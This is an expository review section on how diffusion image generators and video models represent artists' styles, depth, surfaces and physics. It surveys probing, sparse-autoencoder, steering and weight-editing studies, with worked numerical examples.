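In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues could remove an artist's style, such as Van Gogh's, by changing either one matrix in the text encoder or the key and value matrices of two adjacent layers in the U-Net, with comparable results. It is much more likely that Van Gogh's name takes effect through a series of steps, and that breaking any one of them stops it, than that each of these places contains his whole style. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a style is stored where the edit was made.

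In recent generators, including FLUX, everything in the prompt has to pass through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. Kumar and colleagues replaced this layer with one that splits the signal into many separate features, then switched off the features for the style they wanted to remove. On FLUX, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the other methods they tested. But FLUX is unlikely to store Van Gogh's brushwork in this layer, because the layer never receives any part of a picture.

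The same reasoning applies to the key and value matrices that Basu and colleagues edited. In the formula for cross-attention, the keys and values depend only on the encoded prompt, so they are the same at every location in the picture and at every denoising step. The matrices can help determine which strokes and colours go with the name "Van Gogh", but they can't determine by themselves how a stroke should bend around a capybara's ear. That has to depend on weights that also process the unfinished picture, and those weights are presumably used for many other painters' styles as well.

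Different methods also favour different kinds of layer. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied details that a prompt leaves open, such as whether "a photo of a person" shows a man or a woman. Probes trained on activations from each layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally predicted these details better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, even when the prompt specified the answer. Steering the activations of two to four self-attention layers changed the outcome. They tested gender, age and race, so the result may not hold for style. But it shows how swapping prompts is bound to identify the layers where prompts enter, while reading activations may identify those where the picture takes shape.

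A stricter test would transfer a style from one generator to another as well as remove it. Researchers could train two copies of a generator, only the first of them on Van Gogh's paintings, and copy the weights suspected of holding his style into the second. If the second copy could then paint in his style, the copied weights would contain what it had lacked. Dumoulin and colleagues' network comes close to passing this test, because adding a row of 3,000 numbers is enough to add a painting's style. If the transfer failed in a large generator, the result would be ambiguous, because layers trained together may not work with layers from another copy. Even a successful transfer would depend partly on the second copy's existing ability to paint.

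## Style in the activity of the network during generation

Researchers can delete weights or copy them into another generator to test what a style depends on, but this doesn't show what those weights do during generation. The weights stay the same while the network generates an image, so any difference in the network between imitating Van Gogh and imitating Hokusai, or between an early denoising step and a late one, must be in the activations. Researchers therefore look for activation patterns that accompany a style, and test when they appear and whether changing them changes the image.

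### Concepts as directions

For each location in the picture, a layer produces a list of numbers, 1,280 of them in some layers of Stable Diffusion. Such a list is a point in a space with 1,280 dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. The simplest way to look for one is to average the activations $h$ over many prompts that name Van Gogh, average them again over the same prompts without his name, and subtract:

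$$f=\overline{h}_{\text{Van Gogh}}-\overline{h}_{\text{no name}}$$

If a layer had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction $f$ would be their difference, (4, 0). A researcher could then measure how far any activation points in that direction, or add a multiple of $f$ to the activations to strengthen the style.

A concept has its own neuron when its direction runs along a single axis. The superposition hypothesis is a reason not to expect this of every concept. It holds that a network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at a time.

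### Neurons for art styles in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual neurons in CLIP that respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". They studied the last convolutional layer of the part of CLIP that processes pictures. To interpret a neuron, they looked at the pictures and written words that activated it most, and at artificial pictures optimised to activate it. They could interpret 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons, and another 18 per cent responded to several different things that each made sense.

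One group of neurons responds to art styles. Goh and colleagues describe them as detecting "different ways in which an image might be drawn, rendered, or photographed", which is closer to medium and technique than to the style of one painter. They examined other groups in more detail. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 pictures by hand and found that more than 90 per cent of those that activated it most strongly were related to him. They give no such figure for the style neurons, so it is unclear how often those respond to other things.

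Neurons of this kind also respond, more weakly, to things associated with their main subject. A neuron for morning, for example, responds to pictures of breakfast. A Van Gogh neuron might respond to sunflowers as well as to his brushwork. It would then mix his style with his subjects, much as GPT-Image-2 does when it adds cypresses.

Not every concept that CLIP can recognise has its own neuron. In its announcement of the research, OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in the network's activations or as some more complicated structure.

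The neurons that Goh and colleagues studied are in CLIP's image encoder, not in an image generator. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. The style neurons are evidence that training on captioned pictures can produce units for styles. Image generators also train on captioned pictures, but on a different task.

### A concept as a mixture of words

A direction found by subtraction is only a list of numbers, which nobody can read. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, made such vectors readable by building them out of words. Stable Diffusion's text encoder starts with a table that has one vector for each of about 50,000 words and word fragments. Their method, Conceptor, looks for a mixture of these vectors that can stand in for a concept:

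$$w^{*}=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\alpha_i w_i,\qquad \alpha_i\geq 0$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of a word and $\alpha_i$ is its share in the mixture. To analyse "painter", Stable Diffusion 2.1 first generated 100 pictures of a painter. A small network was then trained to choose the shares so that the generator, with the mixture as its prompt, got better at removing noise from those pictures. An extra term in the training objective favoured mixtures made up mostly of 50 words. The method is related to textual inversion, but it builds the new vector from the vectors of existing words.

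"Monet" and "Impressionism" were prominent in the mixture for "painter". Chefer and colleagues also analysed single pictures. They removed one word at a time, generated the picture again from the same noise, and discarded the word if the picture hardly changed. Of 100 pictures of a painter, 67 depended on at least one famous artist's name, although the prompt named nobody. Without those names, the painting on the easel changed completely or vanished.

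This suggests that the generator's representation of paintings in general draws on the styles of particular painters. Chefer and colleagues found something similar for "president", whose mixture included Obama and Trump. However, this evidence is limited because the mixture can contain only single items from the vocabulary. If the generator has a direction for soft outdoor light in short strokes, and no single word names it, the method has to use the nearest word, which could well be "Monet".

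Many different mixtures of words add up to the same vector, because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. But when Chefer and colleagues repeated the analysis with new pictures, about 80 per cent of the ten most important words stayed the same for concrete concepts, and 72 per cent for abstract ones. They attribute this stability partly to the design of the small network, so it isn't purely a property of Stable Diffusion. A word's effect also depends on the other words in the mixture. By itself, "link" produces a video-game character of that name, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two banks.

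None of the 188 concepts analysed was a named artist. The results are therefore evidence about how the generator uses painters' names to represent painting, not about what makes up Van Gogh's style.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder removes the restriction to existing words by learning its own dictionary of directions. It is a small separate network, and the generator's weights stay fixed while it trains. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the dictionary's directions $f_i$ in those amounts:

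$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i f_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. In a common version, training lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises long explanations, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

A small invented example shows how the two terms interact. The activation has only two numbers, $x=(3,4)$, the offset is zero, and the dictionary has three directions: $(1,0)$ for thick paint, $(0,1)$ for strong blue and $(0.6,0.8)$ for a swirling night sky. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of thick paint and 4 of strong blue, or from 5 units of swirling sky. The error is zero either way, but if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the swirling sky.

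Many autoencoders for image generators enforce sparsity more directly. The encoder computes a number for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. In the example, an encoder that multiplies the activation by each direction gets 3, 4 and 5. With $k=1$ it keeps only the 5, and the decoder again rebuilds $(3,4)$ exactly.

Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, used such a dictionary to edit prompts. They trained it on the output of T5, a text encoder that FLUX uses, and compared pairs such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" to find the few features that rose most. Adding those features to the vector for "woman" made the woman in the picture laugh, and adding more of them made her laugh harder. In their examples, adding the plain difference between the two T5 embeddings either changed too little or altered other parts of the scene. The same directions worked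 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which shares the encoder. Most of their edits changed people's expressions, age and accessories. All of them were made to the prompt's embedding, so they affected the image network's activations only indirectly.

### When layout and style take shape

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders on activations from three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4's image network at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. Each autoencoder used 5,120 features to represent activations of 1,280 numbers. To label the features, they generated 40,000 pictures and used other networks to outline and name the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature was active in roughly the area the object occupied.

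With these labels they could predict from the first step where objects would end up. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the locations where features with a similar meaning were active and compared them with the finished picture. The average overlap, in the same measure that Ferrara and colleagues used for attention maps, was about 0.26 in the middle block of the network. If two regions each cover 30 per cent of a picture, an overlap of 0.26 means that they share about 12 per cent of the picture, while two independently placed regions of that size would share 9 per cent on average. The prediction is therefore rough, at least for large objects, but it is remarkable that it works at all, because the network's estimate of the clean picture shows nothing recognisable at that point. By the middle of the process, the accuracy had nearly stopped improving.

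Tinaz and colleagues then changed the activations. In one experiment they strengthened the features for an object such as a dog in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere, to move the dog there. In the other they added a single feature's direction everywhere:

$$\tilde{x}_{ij}=x_{ij}+\beta_{ij} f$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the block's contribution at location $(i,j)$ and $\beta_{ij}$ is the strength of the change. They chose three features for this, which they associated with cartoons, paintings, and sea and sand. An edit counted as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels.

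| Stage of denoising | Object in the intended quarter (chance: 25%) | Successful style edits | Average rise in similarity | Visible change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, which is 0 for identical pictures. Adding the cartoon feature early in generation rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. Adding it in the middle stage gave the scene a cartoon look and left the objects in place, and adding it at the end changed only fine texture. In one attempt to move an object during the middle stage, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a book to the top left of a picture, but the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into a book.

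The result for layout is solid, since 80 per cent is far above chance. The result for style needs more caution because any rise in similarity, however small, counted as a success, so an edit with a purely random effect would succeed about half the time. The late stage also covered half as many steps as either of the others, which left less time for a change to build up. Because each step had its own dictionary, Tinaz and colleagues had to choose the early and late features by how closely their labels matched those of the middle features. A failed edit in the early stage could therefore mean that the early dictionary had no good feature for paintings, rather than that the network had not yet settled the style.

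One of the three "styles", sea and sand, is also subject matter. Its feature had the highest success rate in the middle stage, at 96 per cent, compared with 94 for cartoons and 88 for paintings. No feature represented a named artist, but Tinaz and colleagues applied the same directions to 1,000 different prompts, which is close to testing whether one resource works for many subjects. It appears to do so for a cartoon look.

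If layout comes first and style later, timing might separate Van Gogh's brushwork from his cypresses. A cypress needs a place in the layout, so his name would have to be in the prompt early to produce one. An experimenter could add his name to the prompt only midway through generation and see whether the brushwork appears without the trees. Kamenetsky and colleagues use similar timing to preserve the picture's structure, applying their edits gently at first and more strongly later.

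### What different layers carry

Activity differs between the layers of a generator as well as between steps. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram added a little noise to photographs and other existing pictures and passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several layers, averaged over each picture. On photographs of cats and dogs, features from the narrowest layer, in the middle of the U-Net, grouped the animals by position, such as dogs in profile. Features from a block in the second half grouped them by breed, and those from the next block grouped the photographs by texture, such as grass.

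To check this, Kim and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the same activations. A probe named the right breed 70 per cent of the time from the narrowest layer and 89 per cent from the later block. These figures measure how well breed can be extracted from the activations, not whether the generator uses that information. The best layer depended on the task. For a collection of more varied objects, such as ships and elephants, features from the narrowest layer separated the classes best. One feature from the later block responded to sketches of anything. Nobody had labelled pictures as sketches for the autoencoder, so this is a modest sign that the network distinguishes a manner of drawing from its subject.

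The sketch feature's location roughly matches the results of Basu and colleagues, who swapped prompts in the same generator and found that the layers that control style come just after those that control objects. The best amount of noise varied too. Breeds were easiest to tell apart in almost clean pictures, at step 25 of 1,000, while the features for more varied objects were purest at step 200. In a diffusion transformer, a middle block did best on breeds, and its activations showed much less of the picture's spatial arrangement than the U-Net's did.

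### Recognising painters from a generator's activations

A more direct test is whether a generator's activations identify the style of real paintings. Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos (2024), in *IntroStyle*, found that they do, without training anything. Their method adds a little noise to a painting, passes it through Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an empty prompt and records the activations of one block in the second half of the U-Net. For each channel $c$ they compute the average over the picture, $\mu_c$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma_c$. The distance between two pictures is then

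$$D=\sqrt{\sum_c(\mu_c-\mu'_c)^2+\sum_c(\sigma_c-\sigma'_c)^2}$$

where the primes mark the second picture. If there were only one channel, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first picture and 5 and 5 in the second, the distance would be $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Like a Gram matrix, these numbers don't depend on where in the picture anything is. They are also the very quantities that Dumoulin and colleagues' network adjusts when it switches from one painting's style to another.

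Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos used the same WikiArt test as the designers of the CSD score. It checks whether each picture's nearest neighbour is by the same artist. They also tested on DomainNet, where the "styles" are broad kinds of picture, such as clip art, sketches and photographs.

| Method | Right artist, nearest picture (WikiArt) | Right artist among nearest 100 (WikiArt) | Right kind, nearest picture (DomainNet) |
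|---|---|---|---|
| IntroStyle | 88.7% | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| CSD | 64.6% | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| CLIP | 59.5% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Gram matrices from VGG | 25.9% | 80.4% | – |

The lead over CSD is very large for the nearest picture and disappears among the nearest 100. It comes mainly from the activations, not the formula. When Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos computed Gram matrices from Stable Diffusion's activations instead, they still found the right artist 86.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy changed little with the choice of block, or with the amount of noise up to about step 400 of 1,000, but fell sharply with more noise. They picked the best settings on the same collections that they report, but the results are too stable for this to explain the lead.

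Artists can also be recognised by their favourite subjects, so matching artists isn't the same as matching styles. Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos therefore built a second test that separates style from subject. They used ChatGPT to describe the style and the subject of 100 famous paintings by 50 artists separately. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then generated 12 pictures for every combination of an artist's style and a painting's subject, 60,000 in all. With the real paintings as queries, IntroStyle scored 0.82 for retrieving pictures in the right style, against 0.64 for CSD. For retrieving pictures with the same subject, where a lower score is better, IntroStyle scored 0.11 and CSD 0.18. A method that ignored subject would score about 0.01, so subject still has some influence on the matches.

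That test has its own circularity, because the network used to analyze the pictures also generated them. If Stable Diffusion has a stereotype of an artist's style, a method that shares the stereotype will score higher. But the queries were real paintings, so the activations must link the generator's version of a style to the original.

By Harding's first criterion, this is strong evidence that the activations carry information about style. Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe may learn the task itself hardly applies, because computing averages and standard deviations involves no learning. The generator plausibly uses the information, since the style of a half-visible painting helps predict the strokes still hidden by noise. But Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos didn't test whether it does, because they read the activations without changing them.

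### Interpreting a feature and steering with it

Even a feature with an obvious meaning may fail to control the picture. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder determines when a feature is active, and people interpret the feature from the pictures that activate it. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the network's activity. This may not produce more of what usually activates the feature, because the added direction may have little effect on later layers or may cause a different change in the picture.

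Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, measured how well the two go together in diffusion transformers. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two generators that make a picture in a single step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most and summarised them with SigLIP 2, a network that, like CLIP, places pictures and text in a shared space. Given a request such as "red dress", a program finds the feature whose patches fit the words best. It then adds that feature's direction to the activations, but only in the area of the dress:

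$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat{u}$$

Here $p$ is a location, $M_p$ is 1 inside the dress and 0 outside, $\hat{u}$ is the feature's direction, $R(t)$ is the typical size of the activations at step $t$, and $\rho$ is the strength.

A feature can match "red dress" just because it responds to dresses. Xu and colleagues therefore compared this direct choice with a contrastive one, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and picks the feature closest to the difference. They tested both on 1,000 cases involving colours, materials, patterns and similar details. As a reference, they generated a second picture from a prompt that asked for the change, and used the whole difference between the two pictures' activations as the direction. The table gives the average rise in the edited area's similarity to the request, in thousandths, for 15 dictionaries.

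| Generator | Direct choice | Contrastive choice | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA, the multi-step model behind SANA-Sprint | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

With the contrastive choice, a single feature achieved 69 to 82 per cent of the reference's effect on average, and up to 86 per cent with the best dictionary. With the direct choice, a single feature from the same dictionaries achieved about 56 to 62 per cent. Features with plausible meanings therefore tend to steer in the expected direction, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which of them is chosen.

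These figures are somewhat inflated. For each picture, Xu and colleagues used the strength that gave the highest score, which a user couldn't know in advance. They also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, so any quirk of that network could raise the scores.

A feature can also produce the requested change but disturb the rest of the picture. The contrastive choice disturbed the surroundings less than the direct choice for 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt, but more for all 15 on SANA. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the dress without making the dress fit the request any better. Harding's test requires an intervention to leave other properties alone, and many of these edits would fail it.

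The benchmark covers local details, not artists' styles, which affect the whole picture. Xu and colleagues also report that single features from the same dictionaries can suppress styles. Suppression is in one way better evidence than steering, because a style that disappears when a feature is removed must have depended on what was removed, whereas strong enough steering can make a network do something it would never do on its own. Tinaz and colleagues had to steer very strongly to move objects, which they attribute to connections that carry information around the block they edited. Activations that far outside their normal range are weak evidence about how the network normally places objects.

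### Whose categories are they?

Another objection is that the categories may come from the dictionary rather than the generator. In the small example above, the autoencoder represented the activation $(3,4)$ as a swirling night sky because its training favors using one feature over two. The generator might have computed thick paint and blue separately, and the two might just occur together in many pictures. An autoencoder trained on enough Van Goghs could therefore produce a single "Van Gogh feature" even if the generator has only separate tendencies that often occur together.

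Some features in real dictionaries clearly result from how the autoencoder works. Tinaz and colleagues found some that are active only in one corner or along one edge, whatever the picture shows. They suspect that the autoencoder, which has to use a fixed number of features, uses these when there are not enough meaningful ones. In the block they edited, their dictionaries accounted for only 51 to 57 per cent of the variation in the activations at the middle step, so the dictionaries missed much of what the network computes there.

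An autoencoder can reconstruct activity accurately while using few of its features. One of Xu and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for 99.97 per cent of the variation but used only 1.5 per cent of its features. Presumably a few very large components made up most of the variation, and the autoencoder captured little of the rest. Small choices in training, such as whether to subtract the average activation first, changed the number of usable features by a factor of up to 4.4.

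IntroStyle finds, without using a dictionary, that styles are easy to tell apart in the network's activations. This supports the claim that the network distinguishes styles, but not that it represents each style with a single direction.

Interventions also suggest that the dictionary did not invent its categories. There is no particular reason to expect an invented category to have a consistent effect on new pictures, but the cartoon feature worked on hundreds of prompts. Xu and colleagues also used the dictionaries they had trained on SANA-Sprint to steer SANA, and the features were about as effective relative to the reference. Because the two models are teacher and student, this is weaker evidence than a transfer between unrelated generators would be, but it still makes it unlikely that the directions are accidents of one network's activations.

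This reply has a limit, because a feature that merges several separate ones would pass the same tests. If the generator handled thick paint and blue separately, adding the swirling-sky direction would increase both, and the picture would look more like a Van Gogh, as predicted. To find out whether the feature is merged, an experimenter would have to train several dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations and see whether it stays whole or splits into parts. She could then suppress the parts one at a time. If blue disappeared from a Van Gogh capybara while the thick strokes remained, the generator would have represented elements of his style separately, and the dictionary would have combined them into one feature.

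## What image generators represent about depth, space and physics

A feature for Van Gogh's style may track only patterns that are directly visible in the pixels, such as thick strokes and strong blue. Distance has to be inferred, because the same grey patch could be a nearby pebble or a far-off cliff. A network that tracks distance while it generates a picture must therefore have learned something about scenes as well as pictures. Researchers can look for depth with the same methods they use for style, and the results are easier to check because distance has a right answer.

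People often say that image generators have a world model, but they use the term in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a world model is a set of variables describing a scene, such as how far away each surface is and which way it faces. In the strong sense, it also includes the rules by which the scene changes, which would let a system predict where a thrown ball will land. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the strong sense, defining a physical world model as an engine that simulates real-world dynamics "according to intrinsic physical laws". Generating a still picture requires only the weak kind, so evidence about the strong kind comes mostly from video generators.

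When OpenAI launched DALL-E in 2021, it claimed only that the model offered part of what a 3D rendering engine can do, "with varying degrees of reliability". A rendering engine computes a picture from a complete description of the shapes, lights and camera. DALL-E needed only a caption, which could request a different viewpoint or a fisheye lens. When OpenAI asked for a well-known figure's head at a series of equally spaced angles, the pictures formed a smooth animation of the head turning. A rendering engine would do this by rotating a stored three-dimensional shape. A network might do it just by having learned what heads look like from many sides, so the animation alone doesn't show whether DALL-E represented the head's three-dimensional shape.

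### Depth in the activations of Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, examined the internals of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each. They labeled the pictures with two other networks because generated pictures have no true depth to measure. MiDaS estimates the relative distance of everything in a picture, and TRACER outlines the most conspicuous object. After discarding distorted pictures, flat ones such as comic art, and other unsuitable ones, they had 246 pictures for training probes and 371 for testing them.

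The probes were linear. At each location $m$, a self-attention layer produces a list of numbers $h(m)$, and the probe estimates the depth there as

$$\hat d(m)=w^{T}h(m)$$

with the same $w$ everywhere. The probe therefore can't learn by itself that the bottom of a picture is usually closer than the top. A similar probe sorted locations into foreground and background. Chen and colleagues scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If two outlines each cover 30 per cent of a picture and share 21 per cent, the score is 42/60, or 0.7.

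| Source of the activations | Foreground score, step 5 | Foreground score, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's image network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Its autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| The image network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The network with random weights is a control, like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. It shows that the probes relied on something the network had learned in training. The autoencoder is a second control, which tests whether the compressed picture already contains the depth information and the image network only passes it along. The autoencoder's activations contained some information about the foreground by the end, but very little about depth.

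The probes worked earlier than Chen and colleagues expected. By the second step, a probe could outline the main object, although the picture still looked like noise. By the fifth step, a probe could recover the layout of a hotel room, which MiDaS couldn't recover from the unfinished picture until step 11. This comparison slightly favors the probes, because MiDaS was trained on ordinary pictures rather than half-denoised ones. But the result agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues later found about layout using sparse autoencoders.

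Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They shifted the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same, they adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the network finish the picture. The object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. When they shifted the whole depth map in the same way, the median error between the new picture's depth and the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture.

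These interventions are good evidence that the network uses a distinction between foreground and background when it lays out a picture. They are weaker evidence about distance, because they moved things across the picture and not towards or away from the viewer. In a smaller experiment that did test distance, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map, pushed it further back, and got pictures in which a second object appeared further away. In some pictures it was also blurred, as a camera would blur it. In one it was smaller, but they had already shrunk it in the depth map to obey perspective, so its size adds little evidence. They had to alter each depth map by hand, and they give only a few examples.

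### Surfaces and light

*StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) reports that other hidden properties of a scene are easy to get from StyleGAN, an older type of generator that never received them in training. These include surface normals (the direction a surface faces at each point), albedo (the surface's own colour) and shading (the effect of the light that falls on it). StyleGAN's maps of these properties were also less sensitive to changes in lighting than those of the best purpose-built methods.

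Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, looked for the same variables in several kinds of generator. They added low-rank adapters to Stable Diffusion's attention layers and trained them so that the network turned a photograph into a map of surface normals, depth, albedo or shading in a single pass. The adapters had about 1.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's total. The maps were recognisable after training on 250 labelled pictures and best after 4,000.

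On photographs with measured geometry, Stable Diffusion with the adapters had a median error in surface direction of 12.5 degrees. The adapters were trained on the output of Omnidata, a network that had learned the task from more than 12 million labelled pictures and had a median error of 13.4 degrees. Stable Diffusion's mean error was larger, at 20.3 degrees against Omnidata's 18.9, so it was slightly more accurate on a typical surface but made more large mistakes.

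To test whether the adapters could produce normals on their own, Du and colleagues trained the same adapters on a network with random weights, and got no usable normals. They also found that better generators gave better maps. Normals improved from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, and a version of StyleGAN that made poor pictures of ImageNet's varied objects also gave poor maps.

The random network is a fairly easy control to beat, because any network that has learned good visual features could give an adapter something useful to work with. DINOv2, which isn't a generator, did about as well as Stable Diffusion with adapters of similar relative size. Adapters are also much more powerful than linear probes. With 4,000 pictures, linear probes had a mean error of 28.5 degrees, 8 degrees more than the adapters. Du and colleagues think this is because the information is spread over many layers and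 each probe reads only one, but the adapters may also compute part of the answer themselves. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the generators use this information when they make pictures, so their results satisfy Harding's criterion of information but not her criterion of use.

If a generator uses surface directions, they could also matter for style, because brushstrokes often follow the shape of what they depict. None of these studies tested this.

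### Errors in perspective and shadows

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) checked the geometry of finished pictures. They used a program to caption photographs of rooms and streets, had generators make pictures from the captions, and trained three classifiers to tell the generated pictures from the photographs. Each classifier received one kind of geometric information instead of the pixels: the straight lines in a picture, the outlines of objects and their shadows, or a perspective field, which gives the orientation of each point relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

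Odd textures can also reveal that a picture was generated. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary classifier on pixels and concentrated on the pictures for which it did no better than guessing. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random photograph. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the pictures they concentrated on, the line classifier scored 0.82 for rooms and the perspective classifier scored 0.84 for streets. The classifiers were trained only on pictures from the generator Kandinsky 3, but they also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and SDXL, though not on those from DeepFloyd.

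A classifier may separate generated pictures from real ones using differences that aren't mistakes. Generated rooms might contain fewer lines, for example, or fewer objects with shadows. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of this kind helped to identify generated pictures, although the classifiers did better. The classifiers' scores therefore probably reflect both real errors and harmless differences in composition. Some of the errors are easy to see. In one picture, two chairs cast shadows that would require different lamps, and in another, pedestrians on opposite sides of a street have shadows pointing in different directions. All the generators date from about 2023, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

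Sarkar and colleagues knew of the depth results and didn't dispute them. The two findings are compatible because correct perspective needs much more precision than a rough depth map, as well as agreement between distant parts of a picture. A camera with focal length $f$ projects a point at $(X,Y,Z)$ to the position $(fX/Z,\,fY/Z)$. Take a straight edge that starts at $(X_0,Y_0,Z_0)$ and runs in the direction $(a,b,c)$. After a distance $t$ along the edge, its horizontal position in the picture is

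$$x(t)=f\,\frac{X_0+ta}{Z_0+tc}\;\longrightarrow\; f\,\frac{a}{c}\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

and the vertical position approaches $fb/c$ in the same way. The starting point drops out. All edges that run in the same direction away from the camera, such as the floorboards and ceiling beams of a corridor, must head for the same vanishing point.

If a beam is drawn 2 degrees off and ends 500 pixels from the vanishing point, a line extended from it will miss that point by about 17 pixels, which a careful viewer can detect with a ruler. The best layers in Chen and colleagues' study divide a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, so the miss is about half a cell. A network could have roughly the right depth in every cell and still draw the beam at the wrong angle.

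Shadows raise the same difficulty, because each chair can have a believable shadow even if the network has no variable for the one lamp that lights them both. Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics fail in a similar way, since distant patches don't have to agree. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that more training data won't solve the problem and that generators need a different structure. On the evidence so far, image generators of that period had a world model in the weak sense, in that they represented some of a scene's variables approximately and apparently lacked others.

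### Do video generators follow physical laws?

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested for the strong kind of world model by training video diffusion models on simulated two-dimensional shapes that moved and collided according to classical mechanics. The models received the first frames of a video and had to predict the rest. With a simulator, the researchers could make as many videos as they wanted and knew the correct frames for each one.

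The models almost perfectly predicted new videos that resembled the training videos. On new combinations of familiar elements, they improved as the researchers increased the amount of data and the model's size. They failed on conditions outside the range they had been trained on, and scaling up didn't fix this. Kang and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as case-based, meaning they imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Which example was closest depended most on colour, then on size, then on speed and least on shape. If the closest match in colour moved differently from the closest match in shape, a model would tend to copy the motion of the colour match, even though colour is irrelevant to the physics.

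This is consistent with the evidence that image generators represent depth. A model has to encode colour, size and speed in some form to find similar examples, so it can represent these variables without learning the law that connects them. Kang and colleagues trained their models only on simple shapes, but a model trained on a large part of the world's video might do better. *Phantom* (2026) instead attributes the failure to learn physical laws to the training objective. Training a model to predict the next frame rewards it for frames that look right, but not directly for learning a law.

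Wiedemer, Li and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion about Veo 3, Google's commercial video generator, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). For each of 62 tasks, most of which Veo 3 had not been trained for, they gave it a starting picture and an instruction, made 12 videos and judged the results themselves.

| What the video had to show | Success rate |
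|---|---|
| Objects falling on Earth | 50% |
| Objects falling on the Moon | 50% |
| A bottle cap in water | 58% |
| A rock in water | 83% |
| A room through a rolling glass sphere, upside down | 92% |
| A room reflected in a rolling mirrored sphere | 100% |
| An object from all sides, given one picture of it | 92% |
| A scene repainted in Hundertwasser's style, with nothing moved | 75% |

With 12 videos per task, a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 75 per cent could easily produce a result of 50 per cent. A bigger problem is that some prompts stated the outcome. The prompt for the first task was "The objects fall due to gravity." *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model grasps the scene or just because of the prompt's wording. The water tasks are better, since the prompt said only that a hand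 lets go of the object. But Veo's interface uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and it could easily add that a bottle cap floats. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve some of the reasoning tasks from the picture, but they didn't report such a check for physics.

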